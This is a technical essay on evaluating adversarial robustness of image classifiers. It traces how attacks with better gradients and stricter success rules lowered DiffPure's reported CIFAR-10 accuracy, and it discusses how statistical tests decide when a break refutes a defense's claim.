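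A randomized mixture can have an advantage over a deterministic classifier when the attacker incurs a penalty for altering an image. Suppose an error is worth 1 to the attacker and the penalty is 0.4. If a mixture misclassifies every altered image in 40% of draws, the attacker gains nothing on average. If a deterministic classifier is vulnerable on 40% of images, the attacker alters only those and gains 0.6 on each, an average of 0.24 across all images. The usual threat model has no penalty for changes within the limit, so the mixture loses this advantage.

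*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) also describes the result as applying to restrained attackers. The paper itself proves that approximate equilibria always exist when both players can randomize. The defender then loses nothing by moving first, but this doesn't imply that a random classifier beats every deterministic one.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with two classes, for any random classifier some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. When the attacker incurs no penalty for changing the input, a short argument for this starts from a threshold. Let $h(x)$ be the share of draws in which a defense labels $x$ "cat" instead of "dog". The deterministic classifier answers "cat" whenever $h(x)$ is above a threshold $t$.

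For a cat photograph, the random defense's accuracy under the worst change is the lowest value of $h$ within the limit. The deterministic classifier withstands every change if that value is above $t$. When $t$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of this is exactly that value. The same reasoning works for dogs. The deterministic classifiers are therefore on average exactly as robust as the random defense, so at least one of them must match or beat it.

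This deterministic classifier needs a well-chosen threshold and $h(x)$, which takes many draws to estimate, so it differs from the randomized classifier run with a fixed seed. The result is therefore consistent with purification losing most of its accuracy when a single noise pattern is fixed.

The argument fails with three classes. Photographs of a cat, a dog and a deer could overlap so that each pair has one altered version in common but no version is common to all three. A deterministic classifier can give each shared version only one label, so it can be robust on at most one of the three photographs, and its robust accuracy is at most 33%. A random classifier can choose evenly between the two possible labels for each shared version, which gives 50%. But such overlaps should be rare at a limit of 8/255, where a cat still looks like a cat after any allowed change. If no overlaps exist,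 a perfect deterministic classifier is possible in principle, and randomness can help only because researchers don't know how to train one.

The practical question is whether a random choice among the networks that researchers can train is more robust than the best of them. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random mixture is never less robust than its worst member. It also constructs a case where averaging two members' scores gives a classifier less robust than either. But averaging can also be much better than mixing. In the example with models A and B, the correct class's average lead is 0.8 at every input, so a deterministic average is right everywhere, while the random mixture is right half the time.

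A mixture is more robust than the weighted average of its members only if some images can be altered to fool each of several members, but no single change fools all of those members. To beat the best member, the gain must also make up for including weaker ones. Pinot and colleagues reported that their mixture kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But under Dbouk and Shanbhag's stronger attack, a mixture of this kind was less robust than its adversarially trained first member alone. The mixture's accuracy was 40.71%, about what the first member contributes by handling 90% of inputs, so the second network added almost nothing.

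## Successive estimates for diffusion purification

Researchers have repeatedly attacked DiffPure, a diffusion purification defense, since 2022. Published estimates of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit have fallen from 71% to as low as 10%. Attacks improved, but some researchers also adopted a stricter success rule, so the two estimates don't measure the same thing.

### How DiffPure works

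Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed the defense in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. It normally generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in about 1,000 small steps. DiffPure starts from the input picture $x_a$ instead and adds a moderate amount of noise:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon.$$

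Here $\epsilon$ is normally distributed noise, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, adding a little fresh noise each time, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither network needs training on adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds as much noise as the last 100 of the 1,000 steps can remove. With the usual settings, $\alpha$ is about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness levels out of 255. That is five times the attacker's limit, so the noise was supposed to drown out the attacker's changes.

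Nie and colleagues supported this idea with two theorems, but neither guarantees robustness. The first proves that adding noise brings the distributions of ordinary and adversarial pictures closer together. This would be true of any random change applied equally to both, and the theorem doesn't say how close they are after 100 steps. The second limits the distance between the purified picture $\hat x$ and the original $x$:

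$$\|\hat x - x\| \;\le\; \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\, C_s.$$

The attacker's change is $\epsilon_a$, $\gamma$ grows with the amount of noise, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants. As Li and colleagues point out, this bound is always larger than the attacker's change, so it can't show that purification removes any of that change.

More noise makes attacks harder but also destroys parts of the picture. Li and colleagues tested a faster version of DiffPure with between 100 and 150 steps of noise. As the noise increased, accuracy under attack rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 92.38% to 87.89%.

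### Why exact gradients were hard to compute

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original input. By the chain rule, this means multiplying the derivatives of all 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. Standard software stores every layer's output until the calculation finishes, so memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of memory.

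Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process. It reconstructs the intermediate pictures by solving a second equation backward from the purified picture. Memory use stays constant, but the gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors in the reconstruction are small.

Lee and Kim used a shortcut they called a surrogate process. The attacker removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, computes the exact gradient of this shorter process, and uses that gradient to attack the full defense.

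A third method, gradient checkpointing, gives the exact gradient of the full defense. The attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each step, which takes little memory. On the backward pass, the attacker recomputes one step at a time, calculates its derivative and discards the intermediate values. Du and colleagues found that checkpointing roughly doubled the running time on a related defense. Against DiffPure, their attack took 18 minutes per image, while the adjoint method took 23 on the same hardware.

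Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, developed a version of checkpointing and also changed the loss. They worried that a gradient passing through thousands of layers would vanish or explode, so they added a term that acts at intermediate steps:

$$L_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\; d(x_t, x'_t)\big].$$

$x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$ while DiffPure adds noise, $x'_t$ is the picture at the same level during denoising, $d$ is the distance between them, and $w(t)$ is a weight. Maximizing this term pushes the pictures produced during denoising away from those produced while adding noise. According to Du and colleagues, however, the code for attacking DiffPure still used the adjoint method, so its gradients were approximate.

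### The estimates side by side

All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit. WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are the same kind of classifier, but WRN-70-16 is larger.

| Study | Classifier | Images | Gradient | Success rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WRN-28-10 | 512 | Adjoint | Single draw | 70.64% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WRN-70-16 | 512 | Adjoint | Single draw | 71.29% |
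| Lee and Kim, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | 512 | Surrogate | Single draw | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 512 | Surrogate | Single draw | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | 64 or a multiple | Adjoint, with the extra loss | Single draw | 46.88% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-70-16 | 512 | Exact | Single draw | 45.83% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-70-16 | 512 | One backward pass for ten draws | Single draw, averaged over ten | 42.54% |
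| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-70-16 | 512 | One backward pass for ten draws | Any of 10 | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Probably WRN-28-10 | 256 | Exact | Single draw | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-70-16 | 256 | Exact | Majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-70-16 | 256 | Exact | Any of 10 | 17.19% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | WRN-28-10 | 510 | Exact | Single new draw | 45.69% |
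| Du and colleagues, 2026 | WRN-28-10 | 510 | Exact | Average of 50 new draws | 42.75% |

(The number of images for Kang and colleagues is an inference from their percentages, which all fit whole numbers of sixty-fourths.)

The single-draw estimates fell by more than 20 points in 2023 and have changed little since. All of those after 2022 lie between 42% and 52%. With about 500 images, sampling error alone is about ±4 points. The much lower estimates of 22.66% and 17.19% come from the any-of-10 rule.

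Two of the single-draw estimates, 46.88% from Kang and colleagues and 42.54% from Wang and colleagues, may be slightly too low because chance errors could have counted as successful attacks.

### The effect of better attacks

Lee and Kim compared gradient methods while keeping the rest of the attack, the classifier and the success rule the same. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The better gradients therefore account for the whole 27.5-point difference.

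Accuracy also depended on the attack. It was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. One likely reason is that AutoAttack tends to stop at an image that the defense misclassified only by chance.

Du and colleagues later tested four kinds of gradient with a single new draw on each saved image:

| Gradient used by PGD with EOT | Images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
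|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, which treats purification as if it changed nothing | 510 | 89.22% | 80.39% |
| Adjoint | 60 | 93.33% | 88.33% |
| Surrogate | 510 | 80.00% | 50.39% |
| Exact | 510 | 88.82% | 43.53% |

Du and colleagues give 100 as the number of images for the adjoint method, but their percentages are impossible with 100 images and fit 60. The attack changed the result for only three of those 60. The surrogate and exact results aren't perfectly comparable, because the shorter denoising process already lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 80.00%. Still, the exact gradient lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 30 for the surrogate.

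An attack with exact gradients also needs enough computation. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of 53.52% by Chen and colleagues, who used exact gradients but, in Li and colleagues' view, too few steps or random draws.

Kassis and colleagues credit exact gradients with lowering DiffPure's single-draw accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05%. The 62.11% is a poor baseline because Liu and colleagues measured it with AutoAttack before repairing how the attack chooses images. The repaired attack left 56.25% accuracy, so the drop was closer to eight points than to 14. Lee and Kim had already measured a lower accuracy, 46.84%, with approximate gradients, but they used 200 attack steps, while Kassis and colleagues needed ten to reach 48.05%.

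Estimates also fell on ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is 4/255. With a ResNet-50 classifier, Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 38.71% with a surrogate gradient. Du and colleagues reduced accuracy to 24% with exact gradients. They used only 100 images, but the 95% Wilson interval, from 16.7% to 33.2%, lies below both earlier estimates.

### The effect of a stricter rule

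The experiments by Kassis and colleagues make it possible to separate the gradient from the success rule, because they tested both on the same classifier and 256 images:

| Gradient | Majority of 10 | Any of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 72.27% | 32.81% |
| Exact | 39.45% | 17.19% |

Accuracy falls by 55 points from the top left to the bottom right, almost exactly the drop from the original 71.29% to the later 17.19%. How much each change contributes depends on which comes first. Switching to exact gradients under majority voting lowers accuracy by 33 points, and then switching to the any-of-10 rule lowers it by another 22. In the opposite order, the rule lowers it by 39 points and the exact gradients by 16.

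Better attacks came before the change of rule. On the larger classifier, they lowered the single-draw estimate from 71.29% to 45.83%, a drop of about 25 points. The further 29-point drop to 17.19% probably comes mostly from the change of rule, because Li and colleagues already had exact gradients and found that more steps or draws didn't help. Results from Wang and colleagues support this. The same attack left 42.54% accuracy on a single draw and 22.66% under the any-of-10 rule, a difference of about 20 points.

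A weak attack can look stronger than a good one if it is judged by a stricter rule. BPDA hardly fools DiffPure on a single draw, but it leaves only 32.81% accuracy under the any-of-10 rule, which is less than exact gradients leave under majority voting.

Better gradients still matter when the rule is strict. Kassis and colleagues reran DiffHammer, the attack by Wang and colleagues, with exact gradients, and any-of-10 accuracy fell from 22.66% to 10.16%. Under the standard attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell 14 points, from an earlier 31.05% to their 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues compare 17.19% with 36.91%, which gives a drop of 20 points, but 36.91% is the figure for GDMP, the guided version of purification. Some of these differences may also come from the choice of images, since Wang and colleagues used a sample of 512.

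When the attacker gets only one answer, the estimates agree much more closely. DiffPure keeps 39.45% accuracy with a majority vote over ten draws, 42.75% with an average over 50 draws, and about 46% with a single draw. Kassis and colleagues write that DiffPure "collapses" once an evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submission. That applies to an attacker who can resubmit images, but an attacker with one attempt still fails on roughly four images in ten.

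### What keeps accuracy above zero

One possible explanation for the remaining accuracy is that the long chain of denoising steps still makes the gradient less useful, even when the attacker computes it exactly. Li and colleagues tested shorter chains. They replaced DiffPure's random denoising with a deterministic method, so that the initial noise was the only random part, and varied the number of steps:

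| Deterministic denoising steps | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.50% | 41.21% |
| 10 | 92.18% | 41.02% |
| 5 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 1 | 91.80% | 41.41% |

With one step, the gradient passes through the diffusion model only once, so a long chain can't be the problem. But accuracy under attack was the same as with 100 steps. With the original random denoising, accuracy was 45.83%, so DiffPure keeps most of its remaining accuracy without the long chain or the extra noise during denoising.

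Whether the attacker knows the noise matters. In earlier work by Liu and colleagues, an attacker who knew all the random numbers in advance reduced the accuracy of a similar defense to 16.80%. A better attack on the average over random draws may still lower the estimate of about 45%, but Li's convergence checks suggest that running PGD for longer will not.

To explain why DiffPure is vulnerable, Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack with correct gradients acts on the whole purification process, steering the diffusion model toward pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This contradicts the idea that purification always returns an ordinary picture of the right class. The theorem describes what the attack optimizes but not how often it succeeds, so it is compatible with an accuracy under attack of 40% as well as 0%.

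### Comparison with adversarial training

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure was up to 5.44 points more robust than the best adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks have reversed that ranking. Li and colleagues compared a five-step version of DiffPure with an adversarially trained model from 2023, using the larger classifier for both. They also included ADBM, their own defense, which retrains the diffusion model on attacked pictures so that it learns to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise:

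| Defense | No attack | Each value changes by at most 8/255 | Total change at most 12 | Straight-line distance at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

At the usual limit, the adversarially trained model's accuracy is more than 28 points higher than DiffPure's. Its accuracy of 70.72% still matches the best of the ranked models that *Auto-ART* re-examined in 2026. The accuracies for the two defenses come from different attacks, AutoAttack for adversarial training and PGD with EOT for purification, because each attack works better against that kind of defense.

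DiffPure does far better than the adversarially trained model under the other two limits, which that model was not trained on. These results support Nie and colleagues' claim that protection against unfamiliar attacks is a main advantage of purification. The choice between the defenses therefore depends on whether the defender knows what kind of change to expect.

Combining diffusion purification with adversarial training can give lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training alone. Lee and Kim put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and its accuracy under attack fell from 69.03% to 58.24%. Doubling the number of noise steps lowered it to 52.97%. Wang and colleagues found the same with another adversarially trained model, whose accuracy fell from 60.0% to 51.75% on a single draw. Purification changes images in ways the classifier wasn't trained on, which may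 make it less robust.

### MimicDiffusion

Some later defenses use the input image to guide the denoising, so that the purified image keeps more of the input's content. This also gives the attacker more influence over the result. Lee and Kim tested one such defense, GDMP, and found that its accuracy under attack was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% when the guidance compared pixel values, and 6.88% when it compared image structure.

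MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, to steer the denoising toward a similar image. MimicDiffusion reported accuracies under adaptive attack of 92.67% with the smaller classifier and 92.26% with the larger one.

Kassis and colleagues traced these results to a missing gradient. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it again to learn how the input affects the final image. Standard software doesn't do this by default. In MimicDiffusion, the input affects the classifier only through the guidance, so the original attack had almost no useful gradient information.

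With the missing gradient restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% and 27.73% under a majority vote over 128 draws, and to 2.73% and 4.30% under the any-of-128 rule. The majority-vote results are the fairer comparison with the original 92%, and they clearly show that the claim was wrong. MimicDiffusion was also less accurate with 128 votes than DiffPure was with ten (39.45%), although extra votes usually help the defender.

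The original evaluation of MimicDiffusion could reveal less than DiffPure's. DiffPure's evaluation used the adjoint method, which approximated the right gradient poorly, but the attack on MimicDiffusion left out the only gradient path that mattered. MimicDiffusion's 92% accuracy under attack was about what purification defenses achieve on unaltered images, which should have prompted a check of whether the attack was working at all.

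### The low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that almost completely defeats DiffPure under majority voting. Ordinary attacks often change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, and DiffPure's noise easily hides such fine patterns. The new attack makes smooth changes across whole regions, and these changes survive the noise better.

It passes the picture through a series of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, but here each pixel has its own, and the attacker optimizes them together with a direct change $\delta$ to the picture:

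$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;\; \ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) + c\cdot\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,\,F_\theta(x+\delta)\big) - 0.05,\; 0\big\}.$$

$F_\theta$ stands for the filters with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ falls as the defended classifier moves away from the correct label $y$. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look by comparing a neural network's responses to them. The second term penalizes pictures whose LPIPS distance exceeds 0.05, and the attacker discards any final picture above that threshold but sets no limit on how far an individual pixel may change.

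On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to 2.73% with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one, or seven and eight images out of 256. GDMP's accuracy fell to 0.00% and 0.39%. Each vote combined 128 draws, so the defense must misclassify these images most of the time, not just on occasional unlucky draws.

These results don't lower the estimate for the 8/255 limit, because the altered pictures may lie far outside it. DiffPure's accuracy within that limit is still about 40% under majority voting, and better attacks within the same limit disproved the original claim of 71%. The results also don't show that DiffPure is worse than adversarial training, because accuracy fell to 0.78% when Kassis and colleagues repeated the attack with an adversarially trained classifier, apparently with DiffPure in front of it.

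The low-frequency attack counts against the broader claim that purification protects classifiers from unfamiliar threats. DiffPure handled the two other distance limits in Li's comparison fairly well, but it has almost no resistance to smooth changes of this kind. How serious that is depends on whether the altered pictures still look the same to people. Kassis and colleagues took the 0.05 threshold from earlier work on image watermarks and show examples that look convincing. Having people label a random sample of the altered pictures would give stronger evidence that the original labels still apply and the classifier is wrong.

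## When a break refutes a claim

Whether the lower estimates for DiffPure refute the original one depends on exactly what the original claim covered. Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough to test, such as 90% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. A randomized defense also needs a rule for counting its random answers. The complete claim is then:

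*Under threat model T and success rule R, accuracy on data D is at least c.*

The claim covers every attack that the threat model allows. If $A_R(a)$ is the accuracy on $D$ under attack $a$, counted by rule $R$, the hypothesis is

$$H:\quad \min_{a \in T} A_R(a) \;\ge\; c.$$

Accuracy under any one allowed attack is an upper bound on this minimum. An attack therefore refutes the claim if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $A_R(a)$ lies below $c$. If the claim were true, this would happen by chance at most about 2.5% of the time.

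Papers often omit the rule for scoring images whose predicted label varies between random draws. Kang and colleagues, for instance, define robust accuracy as the share of test images classified correctly within the perturbation limit. This definition doesn't specify how to score an image that gets the right label in half of all draws, so a critic has to infer the rule from the code.

### Premises of a refutation

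The argument assumes that the published number is a claim about all allowed attacks. A number that holds only for one attack isn't evidence of robustness, though it can still be accurate. For example, the 80% for thermometer encoding with adversarial training is correct as a report of accuracy under the original attack, since Athalye and colleagues reproduced it with that attack. Nie and colleagues clearly meant to claim more than accuracy under one attack, since they ran two versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower result to measure "the worse-case defense performance".

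The attack must also stay within the threat model, so critics should measure how far each final image is from the original, as the faulty first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* showed.

To refute a claim about a defense, a critic has to test that same defense. This is difficult because many critics have to rebuild the defense themselves. According to Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding the 2018 defenses took five times as long as evaluating them. If the copy's accuracy on unaltered images differs from the published figure, the copy is probably wrong.

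The images should be a random sample of the data that the claim covers, and both sides should use the same rule for images that the defense misclassifies without an attack. Papers treat these images differently. Under the attack by Du and colleagues, DiffPure correctly classified 233 of 510 photographs, or 45.69%. As a share of the 454 photographs that it classified correctly without an attack, the figure could be as high as 51%.

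### Three verdicts

DiffPure's claim of 70.64% fails this test. Du and colleagues used the same type of classifier and the same 8/255 limit, and checked each saved image with one new draw. The upper confidence limit for accuracy on the attacked photographs was 50.0%. Their copy of the defense had 89.00% accuracy on unaltered photographs, close to the published 89.02%. The attack refutes the claim even though DiffPure still classifies almost half of the attacked photographs correctly.

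The 70.64% is an estimate from 512 photographs. Nie and colleagues report it as ± 0.39, but the choice of photographs alone adds a standard error of 2.0 points. The gap is 25 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 31 after allowing for chance in both samples, so the break still refutes the claim. Lee and Kim had also measured 46.84% with a different attack, so an error by one laboratory is unlikely to explain the gap.

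The margin is much smaller for a claim about ImageNet. Nie and colleagues reported 44.39% accuracy under attack for a WideResNet-50-2 classifier, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Du and colleagues measured 33% on 100 photographs, with an upper confidence limit of 42.7%. This refutes the claim, but two more correct labels would have raised the upper limit to 44.7%, above the reported accuracy.

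A result under a different success rule usually can't refute the original number. Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19% for DiffPure under their any-of-10 rule. If every image had an 84% chance of being labeled correctly in each draw, only about 17% would be labeled correctly in all ten, so the 17.19% is compatible with a single-draw accuracy well above the claimed 70.64%. Their low-frequency attack doesn't refute the claim either, because it doesn't keep to the 8/255 limit.

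The choice of rule can decide whether a break refutes a claim, even when the saved images are the same. Nie and colleagues also claimed 78.58% accuracy when the straight-line distance between the original and altered images is at most 0.5. Du and colleagues measured 70.00% with one new draw (upper limit 73.8%) and 77.65% when they averaged 50 draws (upper limit 81.0%). Only the single-draw result refutes the claim, because its upper limit is below 78.58%. Even that is uncertain, because Nie and colleagues used 75 steps of noise, while Du and colleagues give 100 denoising steps for their diffusion defenses.

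A break tested under different conditions from the claim can still refute it if the difference favours the defender. Athalye and colleagues reduced thermometer encoding without adversarial training to 1% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015. This is enough to refute the claim of 50% accuracy at 0.031, since an attacker with the larger limit can use the same images. Accuracy under the 10-of-10 rule can also refute a single-draw claim, since it is never lower than single-draw accuracy.

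A gap of a few images between two attacks doesn't show which is stronger. With 50 draws per saved image, DiffPure classified 218 photographs correctly under AutoAttack's version of PGD and 213 under ordinary PGD. Even if ordinary PGD broke every photograph that the other attack did and five more, the *p*-value would be 0.06. Du and colleagues call the results very close and use ordinary PGD for most of their other tests. Both results still refute the claimed 70.64%, as long as averaging 50 draws doesn't make the defense weaker than a single draw.

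With one draw, the gap was 11 photographs. Whether that is significant depends on how often the attacks disagreed. In such cases, when results for individual images are missing, *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, sensibly reports whether the confidence intervals overlap but doesn't treat the comparison as a formal test.

### Four meanings of "broken"

People who call a defense broken may mean only that its published number is wrong, which the test above is enough to show. Carlini and colleagues describe a claimed 99% that later work reduces to 80%. They write that "The original result is wrong" and that future papers should cite the 80%. A defense with 80% robust accuracy could still be the best available.

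"Broken" can also mean that the defense's mechanism adds nothing. To show this, a critic has to compare the defended model with the same model without the mechanism, using the strongest attack available against each. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the mechanism is worthless. If two models each score about 45% on separate samples of 510 images, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends six points in each direction, so the mechanism could still add five points. Both accuracies are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower either one. The conclusion that the mechanism adds nothing is safest when the baseline has withstood years of attacks, or when the defended model falls to 0%.

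Carlini and colleagues suggest a related check for defenses that make several changes to a model. The evaluator removes the changes meant to provide security and attacks what is left. If the model still looks robust, the remaining changes are probably interfering with the attack.

A third meaning is that the defense is useless in practice, which depends on its costs and on how often attacks happen. On the photographs that Du and colleagues used, the classifier alone was right on 95.10% of unaltered images, compared with 89.00% behind DiffPure. Suppose a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacked images, and the undefended classifier gets all of those wrong. DiffPure then gives more correct answers overall only if

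$$0.89(1-\pi) + 0.457\,\pi \;>\; 0.951(1-\pi),$$

which requires $\pi$ to be above 12%. If an error on an attacked image costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to 1.3%. Both thresholds would be higher if a stronger attack lowered the 45.7%. Speed matters too, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks. That would limit its use even if the 70.64% were correct.

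In the broadest sense, a break means that the whole approach fails. Showing this requires either a proof that covers every defense of the kind, or an attack that exploits their common principle and works against varied, well-built versions. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses but explicitly avoided claiming that the underlying techniques have no merit. Du and colleagues attacked three purification defenses, leaving them with 45.69%, 40.20% and 7.84% accuracy in single draws. Results this varied are evidence about those three defenses, but not about purification in general.

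### One successful attack

According to Athalye and colleagues, a critic has to demonstrate only one way to bypass a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. This still holds for randomized defenses, where one attack that lowers accuracy far enough refutes the claim.

A single adversarial example refutes only a claim of perfect accuracy, even if the defense is deterministic. If a critic reports that an image fools a randomized defense in 90% of draws, someone who re-tests it with 20 new draws should see about 18 errors. If the 90% figure is correct, they would see 15 or fewer only 4% of the time, so a result that low gives them reason to doubt it.

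Anyone with the model can therefore still re-test a saved image, but the result is an estimated probability. The estimate is fairly precise for a whole set of images. If a second laboratory tests 510 saved images with one new draw each, its result will be within about 4 percentage points of those images' true single-draw accuracy at least 95% of the time. With 50 draws per image, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points.

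### Comparison with a failed replication

Suppose one team reports that a medicine works and a second team finds no effect. The first team may answer that the second trial was too small to have much statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. It may also object that the second team changed the dose or chose different patients.

In adversarial robustness, the original study is usually the one with low power. A defense paper reports that its attack failed on most images, and a later, stronger attack succeeds on many of them. Low power can explain why an attack fails to refute a false claim, but it can't explain away the later attack's success.

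Disputes about procedure, such as those over the number of noise steps in DiffPure and the untested versions of the honeypot defense, are much the same in both fields. But critics of a defense can publish their altered images, so defenders can check the attack on the original model without repeating the search.

A critic can fairly try twenty attacks on a deterministic defense and report only the one that leaves the lowest accuracy, whereas a medical researcher who reports only the best of twenty analyses will often find effects that don't exist. The critic's reported accuracy can't be lower than the share of test images on which the defense withstands every allowed change. If the claim is true, this share will be significantly below $c$ only about 2.5% of the time, regardless of how many attacks the critic tries. For a randomized defense, this argument works only if the reported accuracy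 comes from draws that weren't used to choose the attack.

### Do significance tests protect weak defenses?

Some may object that requiring statistical significance lets weak defenses survive. Attacks on purification are slow, and Du and colleagues needed nine days for each experiment on DiffPure. Few papers re-evaluate defenses. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one for every ten that proposed them. If critics also need large samples, many false claims will go unchallenged, and someone may rely on them.

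The number of images needed depends on the size of the gap, though. For an 80% chance of refuting a claim of $c$ when accuracy under the attack is really $a$, a critic needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{c(1-c)} + 0.84\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{c-a}\right)^2$$

images. For DiffPure's claim of 70.64%, this gives:

| Actual accuracy under the attack | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 45.69% | 28 |
| 65.64% | about 670 |
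| 68.64% | about 4,100 |

Du and colleagues report that their attack takes 18 minutes per image, so 28 images take less than nine hours. Reaching statistical significance takes a lot of compute only when the claim is nearly right, and in those cases there is also a real risk of wrongly declaring the defense broken.

People also don't have to trust a defense just because no one has refuted it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defense to a mathematical theorem. A reader who finds a mistake in a proof stops believing the theorem, even without a counterexample. In their view, people should start by assuming that a defense isn't robust, and a serious flaw in its evaluation is enough reason to stop trusting it.

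They also propose a way to find such flaws, which works like a test of an attack's power:

1. Keep the defended network except for its last layer.
2. For one photograph, generate many slightly altered versions well inside the perturbation limit, and one or more versions at the edge of it.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. The versions at the edge are now known adversarial examples.
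4. Run the paper's original attack on this modified network and see whether it finds an adversarial example.
5. Repeat this for other photographs, and compare the attack with random guessing to make sure the task isn't too easy.

To pass Zimmermann and colleagues' test, an attack must succeed on at least 95% of photographs. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defenses failed. One of these attacks found an adversarial example for only 4% of photographs, although every photograph had one. A flaw in the evaluation code had left part of the network changing during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test, and the defense's accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

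Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is good, since two flawed evaluations also passed. The test would need changes for a defense like DiffPure, where a planted example might fool the network in only some random draws. If a defense's evaluation fails the test, the defense's claim is unsupported, which is reason enough not to rely on the defense. But the claim isn't refuted unless an attack significantly lowers the defense's accuracy.

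### A specimen report

The table shows an adequate report of a stochastic break, using Du and colleagues' attack on DiffPure as the example. The numbers come from their paper or are derived from those it reports. Entries that begin with "Add" are results the paper doesn't give for this attack on all 510 photographs.

*ARMOR++* is a good example of how to handle repeated runs. It runs each attack with three seeds but counts each image once in the confidence interval, and it reports the variation between seeds separately.

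| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | DiffPure has a single-draw accuracy of at least 70.64% on CIFAR-10. The attacker may change each value by up to 8/255 and knows everything except the random numbers. |
| Defense tested | 100 denoising steps and a WRN-28-10 classifier. Accuracy on unaltered photographs is 89.00%, compared with 89.02% in the original paper. |
| Images | 510 random test photographs, including those that the defense misclassifies without an attack. |
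| Attack | AutoAttack's version of PGD with exact gradients, 100 steps and 20 draws per step. The attack saves the misclassified image with the highest loss. |
| Checks on the attack | Add accuracy with twice as many steps, with twice as many draws, and with the defense's random numbers fixed and known. |
| Re-validation | One new draw for each saved image. Add the largest change to any pixel value, measured from the original photograph. |
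| Main result | 233 of 510 correct, or 45.69%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 41.4% to 50.0%. |
| Result under another rule | 42.75% when the defender averages 50 draws, with an interval from 38.5% to 47.1%. Under the same rule, accuracy on unaltered photographs is 93.33%. |
| Variation between runs | Add the standard deviation over at least three complete attacks with different seeds. |
| Verdict | The attack refutes the claim of 70.64%. Robust accuracy could be lower than 45.69%, and the result doesn't show that purification in general fails. |
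| Published material | Add the saved images, the code, the model weights and the number of correct draws for each image. |
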